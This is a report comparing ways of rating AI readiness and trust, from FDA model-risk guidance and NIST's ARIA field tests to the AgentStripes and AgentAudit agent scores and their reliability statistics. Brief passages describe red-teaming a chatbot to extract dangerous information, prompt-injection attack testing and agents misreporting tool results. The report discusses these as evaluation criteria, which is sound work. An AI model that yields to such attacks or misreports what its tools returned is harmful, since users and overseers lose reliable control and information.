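Someone has to justify these numbers. A company that has already paid for a system may be tempted to choose minimums that the system meets. Requiring the company to write down the minimums before it sees the ratings would make this harder.

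### Limiting the claim

Sometimes a system falls short only because its developer claims too much for it. For the European Commission's AI Watch initiative, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues charted the readiness of AI technologies against their generality. Vasquez and colleagues report that only narrow applications reached high readiness. A specialised version of a technology could be at the top of the scale while a general version was still in basic research.

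A nuclear science chatbot could have different readiness levels depending on what its developer claims it can do. If the claim is that it can look up melting points in one handbook, and laboratory staff have used it for this every day for two years, it could be at level 9. If the claim is that it can answer textbook questions on nuclear engineering, and students have tried this in a pilot, it could be at level 7. If the claim is that it can answer anything a nonproliferation analyst asks, and the only evidence is a few benchmark results, it could be at level 3. In this example, the level falls as the claim gets broader, so a single level for "the chatbot" would be misleading whichever claim it was based on.

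Vasquez and colleagues wanted one level instead of a chart, so they turned the idea into a rule for their Unified AI Readiness Level. The assessor rates a system over the full scope stated in its description. If the description covers all of nuclear science but the evidence covers only reactors, the system gets the level that the evidence supports for all of nuclear science, which is usually lower than the level it would get if the description covered only reactors.

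A developer can therefore raise a system's level by rewriting one sentence to narrow the claim, without running new tests. This is partly justified, because a narrower claim is easier to support and tells users where to stop relying on the system. But it works only if the claim is reported with the level and users keep to it. A chatbot rated for questions about reactors will probably still answer one about uranium mining. A test like R2 on the MLCommons ladder, which checks whether an agent stays within its supported tasks, would help catch this.

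Generality is also hard to compare across technologies. An assessor can't easily say whether "any road in the rain" is a broader claim than "any question about reactors", because the two share no unit of measurement.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues drew their charts before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use. Many people now use such chatbots every day, but this is good evidence of readiness only for the tasks people commonly ask for and can check. It doesn't show that a chatbot is both very general and fully ready.

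### Starting from the decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a decision and works back to the evidence that the decision requires. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It doesn't cover AI for discovering drugs or for office work such as drafting an application. The FDA took the main ideas for the first three of its seven steps from an engineering standard for simulations of medical devices:

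1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and whether other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible in this context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

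Model risk is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It depends on two factors. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, whether or not anyone uses a model.

In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify participants at low risk, who would then go home. The company would rely on the model alone for this decision, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low risk might have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence is also high, and so is the model risk.

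Drug B is an injection that comes in multidose vials. A model would check images of every vial to see whether it contains the right volume. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium. If the manufacturer stopped measuring the samples, the model risk would rise even though the model had not changed.

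Step 4 takes more work when the model risk is higher. The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may want full details of the model, its data and its training. It also expects stricter criteria for acceptable performance when the risk is high.

With this approach, the company has to name the decision before it collects the evidence. This avoids a common problem with maturity levels, where it is unclear what to do with a score of 2. Assessing the risk still requires judgement, and companies have a reason to describe their models' influence as low. For example, a company could add a doctor who reviews every recommendation from the Drug A model. If the doctor has two minutes per participant and nearly always agrees, the model is still making the decision in practice. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the model risk with it early, when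 it could ask about such arrangements.

The FDA drew on its experience with more than 500 drug submissions since 2016 that had AI components. It still listed the guidance as a draft in mid-2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

The FDA is considering similar factors for medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reported in August that the agency had published a discussion paper on these devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's two axes are how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. These axes closely resemble model influence and decision consequence. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, supports the axes but wants the FDA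 to refine them.

### Measuring use in a realistic setting

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) has people use a system in a simulated version of the setting where it would work, whereas all the approaches described so far let an assessor work from documents and test results. NIST's definition of context includes the users, their goals, tasks and resources, and the physical, social and organisational surroundings. A system has "contextual robustness" if it works equally well across a variety of real-world contexts and meets the expectations of the users in them.

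NIST began a pilot, ARIA 0.1, in October 2024, and concentrated on applications built on large language models. Five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report. NIST planned three kinds of test: model testing, red teaming and field testing with human participants. If somebody submitted the nuclear science chatbot, the tests might look like this:

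- In model testing, the evaluators send it a prepared set of questions.
- In red teaming, testers try to make it reveal dangerous information or invent a reactor.
- In field testing, people use it to work through a report of a site visit, asking questions in their own words.

According to NIST's *ARIA Design Document*, NIST then analyses and annotates the conversations in the assessment layer to find out whether a risk materialised and what the outcome was. In the measurement layer, it calculates the results with the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx).

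CoRIx combines expert annotations with feedback from the human testers, as a NIST official explained in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The results form a tree, so a reader can start with a summary and follow the branches down to the details. *Branching Out* (2025) formally defines these "measurement trees" and uses CoRIx as its example.

Collecting both kinds of information helps calibrate trust. Suppose experts find a serious error in 12 of 100 conversations, but the testers noticed only 3 of them. An accuracy score would count all 12 errors but would not show that the testers believed 9 of them. Field testing could also have caught the communication problems in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

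The pilot mainly tested the procedure. NIST planned it to be much smaller than the first full evaluation, and seven applications are too few to show whether a good CoRIx result predicts good results at work. The setting was also simulated, and a tester playing an analyst doesn't have the analyst's training, deadlines or fear of accusing the wrong plant.

Another weakness is that NIST did the pilot's "crosswalk" after the testing. This is the step where it decides which questionnaire answers and annotations count towards the measure of a given quality. Once they have seen the data, even careful researchers can drift towards a mapping that makes the results look sensible. NIST says future evaluations can include the crosswalk in their design, which would be better.

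NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for certification or oversight, so a developer shouldn't present a CoRIx result as official approval. Other organisations may run similar tests, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning "ARIA-style" evaluations. If each organisation writes its own scenarios and crosswalk, two results with the same name may measure different things.

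### What buyers can still compare

A rating closely tailored to one task is usually harder to compare with other ratings. How much harder depends on where the scale takes that task into account.

| How the task enters | What a user learns | What a user can compare |
|---|---|---|
| A separate rating for each task | How a system rates for that task | Systems with a rating for the same task |
| A required level set by risk | Whether existing ratings are high enough | All systems on the same scale |
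| A limited claim | How far a stated version has been shown to work | Systems with claims of similar breadth |
| The FDA's context of use | Whether the evidence is adequate for one decision | The risk of different proposed uses |
| Tests in a simulated setting | What happened when people used the system | Systems tested in the same scenarios and scored in the same way |

Required levels keep ratings the most comparable, because the student and the analyst can use the same ratings and differ only in the minimums they set. But a required level can't make a general rating specific to a task. If all of a chatbot's tests covered general science, raising the minimum only rules it out, and the analyst still doesn't know how well it answers nuclear questions.

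Tests in a realistic setting can answer that question, but they cost much more. A hospital that field-tested a chatbot would learn a lot about its own patients and staff, but another hospital could reuse the result only if its patients, staff and procedures were similar. A scale can instead hold the setting constant for everyone, as AgentStripes does with its fixed reference context. This makes systems easier to compare but leaves each buyer to work out how far its own setting differs.

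It makes sense for most buyers to spend more on assessment as the stakes rise. The student only needs to check that a published rating meets a low minimum. The safety analyst's employer could use published ratings to narrow 20 systems to 3, test those on questions from its own reactors, and run a field test of the best one with its analysts. It would then have strong evidence about one system for one job and weaker evidence about the other 19.

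## How separate judgements are combined into a level

A buyer comparing 20 systems would like one number for each, but most assessments produce several. The rule used to combine them can change the result greatly. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the separate scores.

- **Average:** (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n. Dotan and colleagues combine their statement scores this way.
- **Weighted sum:** w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, combine ten scores for an AI agent into a "Composite Trust Score" from 0 to 100.
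- **Minimum:** min(x₁, …, xₙ). Babula, Bertch and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, describe a scale on which a simulation's overall score is the lowest of eight.
- **Every criterion met:** the highest level k for which the system meets all the criteria for level k and the levels below it. The TCMM and the PCMM use this rule within each dimension.
- **Score with gates:** min(s, g), where s is the level that the score alone would earn and g is the highest level that the gates allow. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, rate released versions of AI agents this way.
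- **No combination:** report the whole profile (x₁, …, xₙ). Steinmetz and colleagues do this with the TCMM's five dimensions.

### Two profiles under each rule

On the TCMM, ChatGPT's ratings for performance characterization, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability are (2, 2, 1, 2, 3), and PhaseNet's are (3, 1, 2, 1, 1). ChatGPT was rated on nuclear science questions and PhaseNet on Italian earthquakes, so these ratings should not be used to rank the two systems. The example only shows how the arithmetic works, and its weights and gates are invented.

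| Rule | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on performance characterization and the rest split equally | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Average, capped at 1 unless safety and security is at least 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average, capped at 1 unless performance characterization is at least 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| No combination | (2, 2, 1, 2, 3) | (3, 1, 2, 1, 1) |

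Requiring every criterion in all five dimensions would give the same result as the minimum.

The two systems have nearly opposite profiles but the same minimum. Under the weighted sum, PhaseNet scores higher than ChatGPT once performance characterization has more than about 43% of the total weight. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the profiles can therefore choose which system ranks higher.

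Now suppose that a buyer requires level 3 for performance characterization and level 2 for everything else.

| Dimension | Required | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 3 | 2 (short) | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 2 | 1 (short) |
| Transparency | 2 | 1 (short) | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 2 | 1 (short) |
| Usability | 2 | 3 | 1 (short) |

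ChatGPT falls short on two dimensions and PhaseNet on the other three. The buyer couldn't learn this from any of the single numbers, and could wrongly conclude from some of them that a problem had been fixed. The required levels average 2.2. If ChatGPT's usability rose to level 4, its average would also be 2.2, but it would still fall short on performance characterization and transparency. If its transparency rose to level 2 instead, its minimum would match the lowest required level, but its performance characterization would still be too low. ChatGPT would pass the gate on safety and security, and the buyer would see neither shortfall.

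Oberkampf and colleagues recommend a comparison like this for simulations. They mark each element green if it meets the requirement, and yellow, pink or red if it is up to one, two or three levels short. In their example, the assessed levels are (1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0) and the required ones are (2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3). A manager would learn from the averages, 0.8 and 2.0, that the project is behind, but would also learn from the colours that the analysis of uncertainty, three levels short, needs the most work. Oberkampf and colleagues found it difficult to get people to set the required levels, but useful, because it started conversations between the simulation's developers and its customers.

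### Why averages can mislead

Levels are ordered, but averaging them assumes that the steps between them are equal, which may not be true. Suppose one system is at level 2 on all five dimensions, for an average of 2.0, and another is at level 3 on two dimensions and level 1 on three, for an average of 1.8. Going from level 2 to level 3 can mean testing a system on the target task for the first time, which may be worth far more than the step from level 1 to level 2. If it is worth three times as much, the assessor could number the levels 1, 2 and 5. The second system's average would then be 2.6, higher than the first system's 2.0, even though neither system had changed.

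The TCMM's five dimensions also measure different things, as do the six elements of the PCMM, which Oberkampf and colleagues call "apples and oranges".

A finer scale does not stop strong scores from making up for a dangerous one. Nag and colleagues, who developed AgentAudit in an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, give security a weight of 8%. An agent that scores 90 on the other nine modules and 10 on security would get a weighted sum of 83.6. They therefore cap the total at 30 if any of three scores is 29.9 or below:

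- security
- tool faithfulness, which is whether the agent accurately reports what its tools returned
- execution integrity, which is whether it kept to the expected steps

The cap deals with the worst cases but makes the total jump when a score crosses the threshold. If the same agent scored 29.9 on security, its total would be 30, but if it scored 30, its total would be 85.2. Instruction integrity is whether the agent is still working on the user's original request. Its weight of 15% is the joint highest, yet oddly it does not trigger the cap, so an agent could score zero on it and 100 on everything else and still total 85. In practice, an attack that replaced the user's request would probably lower the security score too. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the weights.

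### The weakest link

NASA began work on its standard in 2005, partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia two years earlier. The scale rates eight factors from 0 to 4, including how well the results match real data, how good the inputs are and how qualified the people are. Early drafts combined these scores using a weighted average. During the final review by its Engineering Management Board, NASA switched to using the lowest score, on the principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Oberkampf and colleagues had also argued against averaging in 2007, comparing it to calculating a chain's breaking strength from the average strength of its links.

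Using the lowest score as the overall level makes sense when a system depends fully on every quality being scored, but that isn't always the case. PhaseNet's level 1 for safety and security matters little if the model only processes old recordings. On NASA's scale, a simulation could match real-world data and still score 1 overall because the person who ran it had an engineering degree but no formal training in simulation. That score might be a good reason to get a second opinion before a launch, but it would be a poor summary of what is known about the simulation.

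Using the minimum as the overall score also hides progress on the other factors. If a team raised seven factors from 1 to 4 and left the eighth at 1, the overall score would stay at 1. Adding a factor can lower the minimum but never raise it, so scales with more factors will tend to give lower results.

NASA reduces these problems by requiring teams to report all eight factor scores with the overall one. Within five of the factors, it also lets a strong technical review partly make up for weak evidence. The score for each of these factors is (1 − w)E + wR, where E is the score for the evidence, R is the score for the review, and w is at most 0.3. Babula and colleagues use the maximum weight in an example about the James Webb Space Telescope, because a team at NASA was independently checking the contractor's simulations. With that weight, evidence at level 2 and review at level 3 give a score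 of 2.3. A factor with no evidence could score at most 1.2, even with a perfect review.

### Gates added to a score

AgentStripes lets high ratings offset low ones but also sets strict limits. Naik and colleagues rate up to 40 capabilities of an agent from 0 to 3, such as whether it keeps passwords out of its published code. They divide each rating by 3 and multiply it by a credit for the evidence, which is 0.5 for documentation, usually 0.7 for code, and up to 1 for independent tests. The agent's score, out of 100, is a weighted average of the results, with more weight on capabilities whose failure could do more harm. The agent earns one "stripe" for every 12.5 points, up to seven.

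The gates then limit the number of stripes. An agent gets none if it lacks a basic capability, for instance if nobody else could run it. It gets at most one if any of the main safety capabilities is less than adequate, and at most two until somebody has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs. In one example, an invented agent scores 51.25, enough for four stripes, but gets two because nobody has demonstrated its safety behaviours in runs.

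Naik and colleagues use gates where strength elsewhere can't make up for a weakness. They use a score for everything else, because agents differ too much for one sequence of improvements to suit them all. This division is sensible, but it means the levels depend heavily on where the gates are set. In their trial on 30 agents, the thresholds decided the levels and the weights hardly mattered.

The score also mixes the quality of a safeguard with the quality of the evidence for it. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 0.50, while an adequate one that the assessor found in the code scores 0.47. Naik and colleagues therefore also report the ratings and the evidence separately.

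Naik and colleagues report two scores for their example because the assessor could not rate one of the ten capabilities. Leaving that capability out gives 51.25, and counting it as zero gives 48.24, which is enough for only three stripes. A plain average that skipped unrated capabilities could give an agent a higher score for being hard to check.

### Advice from the authors of the PCMM

Oberkampf and colleagues "strongly recommend" against combining PCMM scores, whether across the six elements, the parts of a system or several systems. They recognise that the pressure to condense information for decision-makers can be irresistible, so they want any summary to include the minimum, average and maximum scores.

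In the paper's example, a system has four parts, each with six scores, and the 24 scores are summarised as (0.0, 1.1, 2.0). A manager can see from the zero that something is badly neglected, which the average of 1.1 alone would not show. To find out what, the manager has to go back to the full scores, which include three zeros in two of the parts.

The summaries for the two TCMM profiles would be (1, 2.0, 3) and (1, 1.6, 3). They differ only in the average, so they still don't show that the profiles have nearly opposite strengths. Reporting all five dimensions would be hardly more work.

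### Combining evidence by probability

Another approach is to estimate the probability that a system is good enough, given all the evidence. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (Lin and Dinh, 2020) does this for simulations, building on the PCMM's idea of maturity levels. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked claims in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims that support it.

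Their case is a simulation of a flood that breaks into a nuclear plant and disables its diesel generators. The main claim is that the simulation adequately predicts the force of the water on the structures. This depends on whether its predictions match experiments and whether those experiments apply to the real flood. The network needs four kinds of input:

- a grade for each piece of evidence, such as whether an experiment is relevant
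- a probability that each grade is right
- conditional probabilities, which link each claim to the claims that support it
- a weight for each experiment

Lin and Dinh give these conditional probabilities for whether an experiment's data apply:

| What is known about the experiment | Probability that its data apply |
|---|---|
| Relevant, with sufficient scale and acceptable measurement errors | 1 |
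| Relevant, with sufficient scale but unacceptable measurement errors | 0.6 |
| Relevant, with acceptable measurement errors but insufficient scale | 0.2 |
| Relevant, but with insufficient scale and unacceptable measurement errors | 0.05 |
| Not relevant | 0 |

If the predictions match a relevant and accurate experiment that was too small in scale, the probability that the data apply is 0.2. Lin and Dinh put the probability that the simulation is adequate at 1 if the data apply and 0.25 if they don't. The overall probability that the simulation is adequate is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%.

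Two experiments tested whether a simulation was adequate. A dam-break experiment alone gave a 100% probability that it was, while an experiment with moving solids, whose scale was too small, gave 36% on its own. Weighting these probabilities by 0.73 and 0.27 respectively gives a combined probability of 83%.

This last step is a weighted average, so the result depends on who chooses the weights. When Lin and Dinh varied the relative weight of the two experiments, the result ranged from 64% to 100%. When they assigned a 50% probability that the experiments' scale was sufficient, the result fell to 71%. They describe the conditional probabilities for the data as arbitrary, though informed by expert knowledge. But the method lets a reader see each assumption and test how much it matters, which is hard to do with an expert's overall impression.

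A probability can also be used directly to calculate expected losses. Using invented losses for each level of flood damage, Lin and Dinh calculated an expected loss of $50 with the 83% probability that the simulation was adequate, and about $72 with a 50% probability. They present this as a 30% saving. But the flood would do the same damage either way, so the saving is real only if 83% is closer to the truth than 50%.

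Using the method with the TCMM would take a lot of work because five dimensions with four levels each have 1,024 possible combinations. Experts would need to give a probability for every combination, unless they grouped the dimensions into a few intermediate claims as Lin and Dinh did.

### Which rule for which use

The full profile is the best way to communicate the results. A slide with room for only one line could give the lowest level and its dimension, such as "level 1, for transparency", and link to the rest.

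Deciding whether to accept a system requires a minimum level for each dimension, and a high level on one dimension can't make up for a low level on another. Using the lowest level as the overall level gives the same decision only if every dimension has the same required level. Combining the judgements into a probability may be worth the extra effort when the stakes are high and the evidence conflicts, provided the experts also show how much the result changes when their assumptions change.

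Progress is harder to track with a minimum or with gates, because the result may stay the same for a year and then jump. An agent with enough points for four stripes could go from two to four as soon as its developer demonstrated the safety behaviours. An average changes with every improvement, which is why Dotan and colleagues use it to follow a company over time, although they expect that organisations might not know how to interpret the result. A team could instead count the requirements it has not yet met. In the example above, that is two for ChatGPT and three for PhaseNet, and improvements beyond the requirements don't lower the count.

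## How far a rating depends on the assessor

Every rule for combining scores starts from separate judgements, and two careful people may judge the same system differently. Suppose two assessors use the TCMM to rate the nuclear science chatbot. One gives it level 3 for safety and security, and the other gives it level 2. The buyer can't tell which level to believe without finding out why the assessors disagree.

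### Why assessors disagree

The criteria may be too vague. At level 3, Steinmetz and colleagues expect a system to prevent both direct and indirect attempts at misuse. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, one assessor may call that prevention and another may not. A more exact criterion or a set of examples with agreed ratings would help.

The assessors may also have seen different evidence. Perhaps one read a confidential red-teaming report and the other had only the vendor's website. They can test this by exchanging documents and rating the chatbot again. If they then agree, the criteria were probably clear enough.

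Two assessors sometimes reach different levels because they rated different things. One may have looked at the public version of a chatbot, and the other at a version that runs on a laboratory's own computers, where nobody outside can read the analysts' questions. Both levels could then be correct. A TCMM level also depends on whether parties that the user trusts handle security, so two organisations could properly reach different levels for the same product if only one of them trusts the supplier.

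Finally, an assessor may want a particular result. The vendor's employee would like a high level, and so might a manager who has already bought the system. They can read a vague criterion generously, ignore unfavorable evidence or choose the easiest version to rate. Clear criteria, shared evidence and a stated scope also limit how much an assessor's bias can affect the rating.

### Three views of subjective judgement

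Dotan and colleagues call the subjectivity of their scores "a feature, not a bug". They argue that no guidelines can cover every organisation's circumstances, so evaluators will always have to decide what counts as evidence and which details matter most. The guidelines are meant to help evaluators express those judgements clearly. Written evidence lets other people check a judgement, gives the company a reason to keep records, and shows the company what a particular evaluator means by a score of 3.

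This works well when the evaluator and the company can talk to each other, but badly when a buyer compares a 3 from one evaluator with a 4 from another, because the difference may come from the evaluators rather than the companies. Dotan and colleagues seem to recognise that not all of this variation is useful, since they planned to record how groups of people use the questionnaire so that later evaluators could see which scores a given practice usually earns.

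Steinmetz and colleagues accept "some subjectiveness in criteria" because they designed the TCMM for many kinds of system. A criterion about measuring uncertainty, for example, has to make sense for both a chatbot and an earthquake detector. They rely on an expert who knows the system, and they mainly want the ratings to prompt and structure a conversation between developers and users. They also let people treat some criteria as vital or irrelevant for a particular use. That is sensible for one project, but if two experts drop different criteria, the levels they assign no longer mean the same thing.

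The expert who knows a system best is often somebody who built it. Samuel Myren, for example, is an author of both the TCMM paper and the study behind the PhaseNet ensemble that the paper rates. The ratings don't look inflated, since three of the five are at level 1. A company selling a product would have more reason to rate it generously than researchers illustrating a method. The paper rates each system only once, so readers can't tell how closely a second expert would agree.

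A third group tries to fix the rules tightly enough that the assessor hardly matters. Vasquez and colleagues did this with RAIL's panel of language models. Naik and colleagues did the same with AgentStripes and also measured how often repeated assessments gave the same result. Measuring this takes more work, but anyone who will act on a level without speaking to the assessor needs to know how repeatable that level is.

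### How AgentStripes rates an agent

Naik and colleagues at the Indian company Algen.AI published AgentStripes in October 2026. It rates one released version of an AI agent on 40 capabilities in 12 areas, such as tool design, human oversight and security. One capability is that each run has limits on steps, time and spending. Another is that someone else can run the agent by following the documentation.

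Assessors rate each capability 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong), and separately grade the evidence for it, from documentation (lowest) to independent testing (highest).

The gates give the levels most of their meaning:

| Stripes | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: a basic capability is missing, or the assessor could not check it |
| 1 | The documentation explains the agent's purpose and tools, other people can run it, and its published files contain no passwords |
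| 2 | All the main safety capabilities that apply are at least adequate |
| 3–4 | The developer's own runs demonstrate the safety behaviours |
| 5–6 | A test suite that anyone can rerun, or the assessor's own tests, demonstrate them |
| 7 | Testers independent of both the developer and the assessor demonstrate them |

An agent also needs a minimum score for each level, and within the pairs 3–4 and 5–6 the score makes the only difference.

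The tests for the upper levels are strict. To show that an agent keeps outside content separate from its instructions, testers must run at least 20 attacks that the developer has not seen, at least five times each, and none may trigger an action with real consequences. An agent that resists each attack 99% of the time would have only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent runs without a failure.

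The assessment itself combines ordinary programs with language models:

1. Programs scan the agent's files for facts that limit a rating. For example, a password in the published code rules out any credit for protecting secrets.
2. Another program compiles a dossier of up to 90,000 characters from the agent's documentation, settings and code.
3. Three language models act as judges. Each rates every capability and quotes passages in support, but abstains if the answer could be in a file outside the dossier.
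4. A program checks that each quoted passage exists where the judge placed it, and drops ratings that have no valid support.
5. The median of the remaining ratings becomes the result, provided that at least two remain.
6. Fixed rules turn the results into a level.

Naik and colleagues lower an agent's level if it fails a requirement. If the judges could not check a requirement, the level is "undetermined", and the report gives a range such as 0 to 1.

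Naik and colleagues also want every report to identify the assessor as the developer, a potential adopter or an independent party. The developer may dispute a rating, and the dispute stays in the report. A level applies only to the version assessed, and after twelve months that version needs a new assessment before the level can be reused. They do not intend the levels for certification, public rankings or approving an agent for use.

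### The trial on 30 public agents

For the trial, Naik and colleagues chose 30 public projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. All were written mainly in Python, had at least 500 stars from other users and had been active recently. They included coding agents, business agents and frameworks for building agents. The judges were Claude models from Anthropic, nearly always Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The assessors used only code and documentation and did not run the agents, so under the gates no agent could get more than two stripes, however good it was. Seventeen agents got one stripe and one got two. The levels of the other 12 were undetermined, with nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two.

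Naik and colleagues then looked at all 22 cases, spread over 15 agents, where the judges could not rate a capability that a gate depends on. In every case the missing material was in the published release but not in the dossier. It was a file of code or data in 19 cases, and a section of the introductory document after the 6,000-character cut in the other three. One judge noted that the documentation claimed the agent ran code in an isolated environment and that a package for this existed, but that the dossier did not include the relevant code.

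The 12 undetermined results therefore reflect limits of the assessment, and the agents might be better or worse than the lower end of their ranges. The same can happen in an assessment done without software. An auditor who asks for a company's policies but never its test logs will be unsure about its testing, no matter how the company tests.

### Repeating the ratings

Naik and colleagues compared panels in three ways to find out how much the results depended on the judges. In these comparisons, an undetermined level counts as the lower end of its range.

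| What changed | Agents | Same level | Kappa for the levels | Alpha for single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| The panel, with the new judges strictly confined to the dossier | 30 | 27 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| The panel and, for most agents, the dossier | 22 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by luck. In the comparison of 30 agents, the first panel put 9 agents at zero stripes, 20 at one and 1 at two. The second panel put 10 at zero, 19 at one and 1 at two. If both panels had handed out these levels at random, they would still have matched in (9 × 10 + 20 × 19 + 1 × 1) / 900, or about 52%, of cases. Kappa is

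κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The panels matched in 90% of cases, so κ = (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.79. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The two sets of levels matched for 50% of the 22 agents. That is only slightly more than the 45% or so that chance alone would have produced, given the kappa of 0.09. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.24 to 0.42. Even a kappa of 0.42 would be poor for a rating that people want to rely on.

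Yet the single ratings behind these levels agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure in the last column, works on a similar principle:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The version that Naik and colleagues used accounts for the order of the ratings, so a 0 against a 3 counts as a bigger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, and 0.81 is well above it.

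Both results can be true because alpha covers only the cases where both panels gave a rating. Of the 871 pairs of results on single capabilities, 219 differed. In 103 of these the panels gave different numbers, and in the other 116 only one panel gave a rating.

A gate can't leave out abstentions. Suppose two panels give an agent identical ratings on 39 capabilities. The first panel also sees the descriptions of the agent's tools and rates them 2. The second panel's dossier doesn't include those descriptions, so its judges abstain. Alpha for the 39 shared ratings is 1, which means perfect agreement. But clear tool descriptions are a basic requirement, so the first panel gives the agent one stripe, while the second panel's result is "undetermined, 0 to 1".

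This seems to have happened often in the trial. Kappa for whether the panels could rate a gate capability at all was 0.81 in the comparison of 30 agents, where the dossier stayed the same, but 0.29 in the comparison of 22. High agreement on single ratings is therefore weak support for an overall level. A buyer who plans to use the level should ask how often repeated assessments produce the same one.

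The 22 comparisons can't completely separate the effect of a new dossier from that of a new panel. The other two comparisons suggest that the dossier mattered more, since new panels with the same dossier nearly always reached the same level. The eight agents in the smallest comparison were not randomly selected, but the comparison of all 30 agents supports the same conclusion.

Naik and colleagues also tried a dossier that put files with safeguard-like names first. It differed from the original for nine agents, and 23 of their 54 safety ratings changed, compared with 6 when only the panel changed. None of the nine agents' levels changed, so a change in the evidence doesn't always affect the final result.

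Vague criteria led judges to disagree even when the evidence stayed the same. Alpha within the first panel was below 0.667 for 10 of the 40 capabilities. Among the gate capabilities, it was lowest, at 0.22, for the requirement that an agent report or handle errors and never silently ignore them. It was unclear whether an agent has reported an error if it only writes it to a log that the user never sees. When one judge found a shortfall on this capability, another judge agreed only about a quarter of the time, compared with 88% for isolating the code that an agent generates and runs. Naik and colleagues plan to tighten the wording so that logging alone earns at most a 1.

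Alpha can be low even when a criterion is clear. It was 0.50 for whether other people can run the agent, although 74 of the 80 ratings were a 2. When nearly all ratings are the same, chance would produce very little disagreement, so a few different ratings are enough to lower alpha. None of the six other ratings was low enough to fail the gate, so the disagreement didn't change anyone's level.

### Judgement moves into the rules

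Fixed rules move some decisions from the assessor to whoever wrote the rules. Naik and colleagues tested how much their own choices mattered by recalculating the results 2,000 times with different weights, evidence credits and stripe widths. No recalculation changed more than one of the 30 final levels.

The levels depended more on the gate thresholds than on the weights. If the safety gate had required a basic safeguard instead of an adequate one, 13 of the 30 levels would have changed, and 14 agents would have had two stripes. Naik and colleagues chose the thresholds by their own judgement, without outside experts, and have not checked them against any record of harm. Disagreements about an agent's level will therefore usually be about the thresholds, even though the weights look more subjective.

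The ratings also depended on how the rules treated missing evidence. An earlier set of rules ignored gate capabilities that nobody could rate. Applied to the same judges' answers, those rules put no agents at zero stripes, 26 at one and 4 at two, while the current rules put 9 at zero, 20 at one and 1 at two. The current rules better reflect what the assessors didn't know. But Naik and colleagues adopted them after seeing the earlier results, so a fresh sample would be a better test.

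A rating also depends heavily on scope. AgentStripes assumes an agent that uses tools, handles outside material and can change things in the world. Controls on consequential actions and isolation of generated code matter much less for an agent that only reads, such as an assistant that searches a company's documents. When Naik and colleagues removed these two requirements from the safety gate, 10 of the 30 levels changed, all from one stripe to two. A buyer with a read-only task could therefore reject an agent for lacking safeguards that the task doesn't need.

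A rating also depends on whether the assessor counts safeguards that users have to switch on. Six of the seven frameworks failed the safety gate, three of them only because a safeguard was off by default: human approval in langgraph, a step limit in agno and isolated execution in OpenAI's openai-agents-python. A developer who can switch the safeguard on would reasonably give the framework credit for it, but someone who plans to use the framework as it comes would not.

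Developers can also exploit fixed rules by meeting them only technically, for example with a step limit of ten million or an approval step that approves everything by default. Naik and colleagues expect the runs at the higher levels to expose such tricks, but their trial had no evidence from qualifying runs. Below three stripes, a human assessor might notice something odd that the rules miss.

### How well do people agree?

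No person rated the 30 agents, so the repeat tests can't show how well human assessors would agree with the models or with each other. All the judges also belonged to one family of models and received the same instructions, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, which would raise their agreement while making their ratings less accurate.

The program found 99% of the first panel's quoted passages in the files, so the judges rarely invented text, but nobody has yet checked whether the passages support the ratings. Naik and colleagues also developed the method, ran the trial themselves and revised their software three times after seeing results from the same 30 agents. The matches on 27 of 30 levels are therefore good evidence that the ratings are consistent, but little evidence that they are right.

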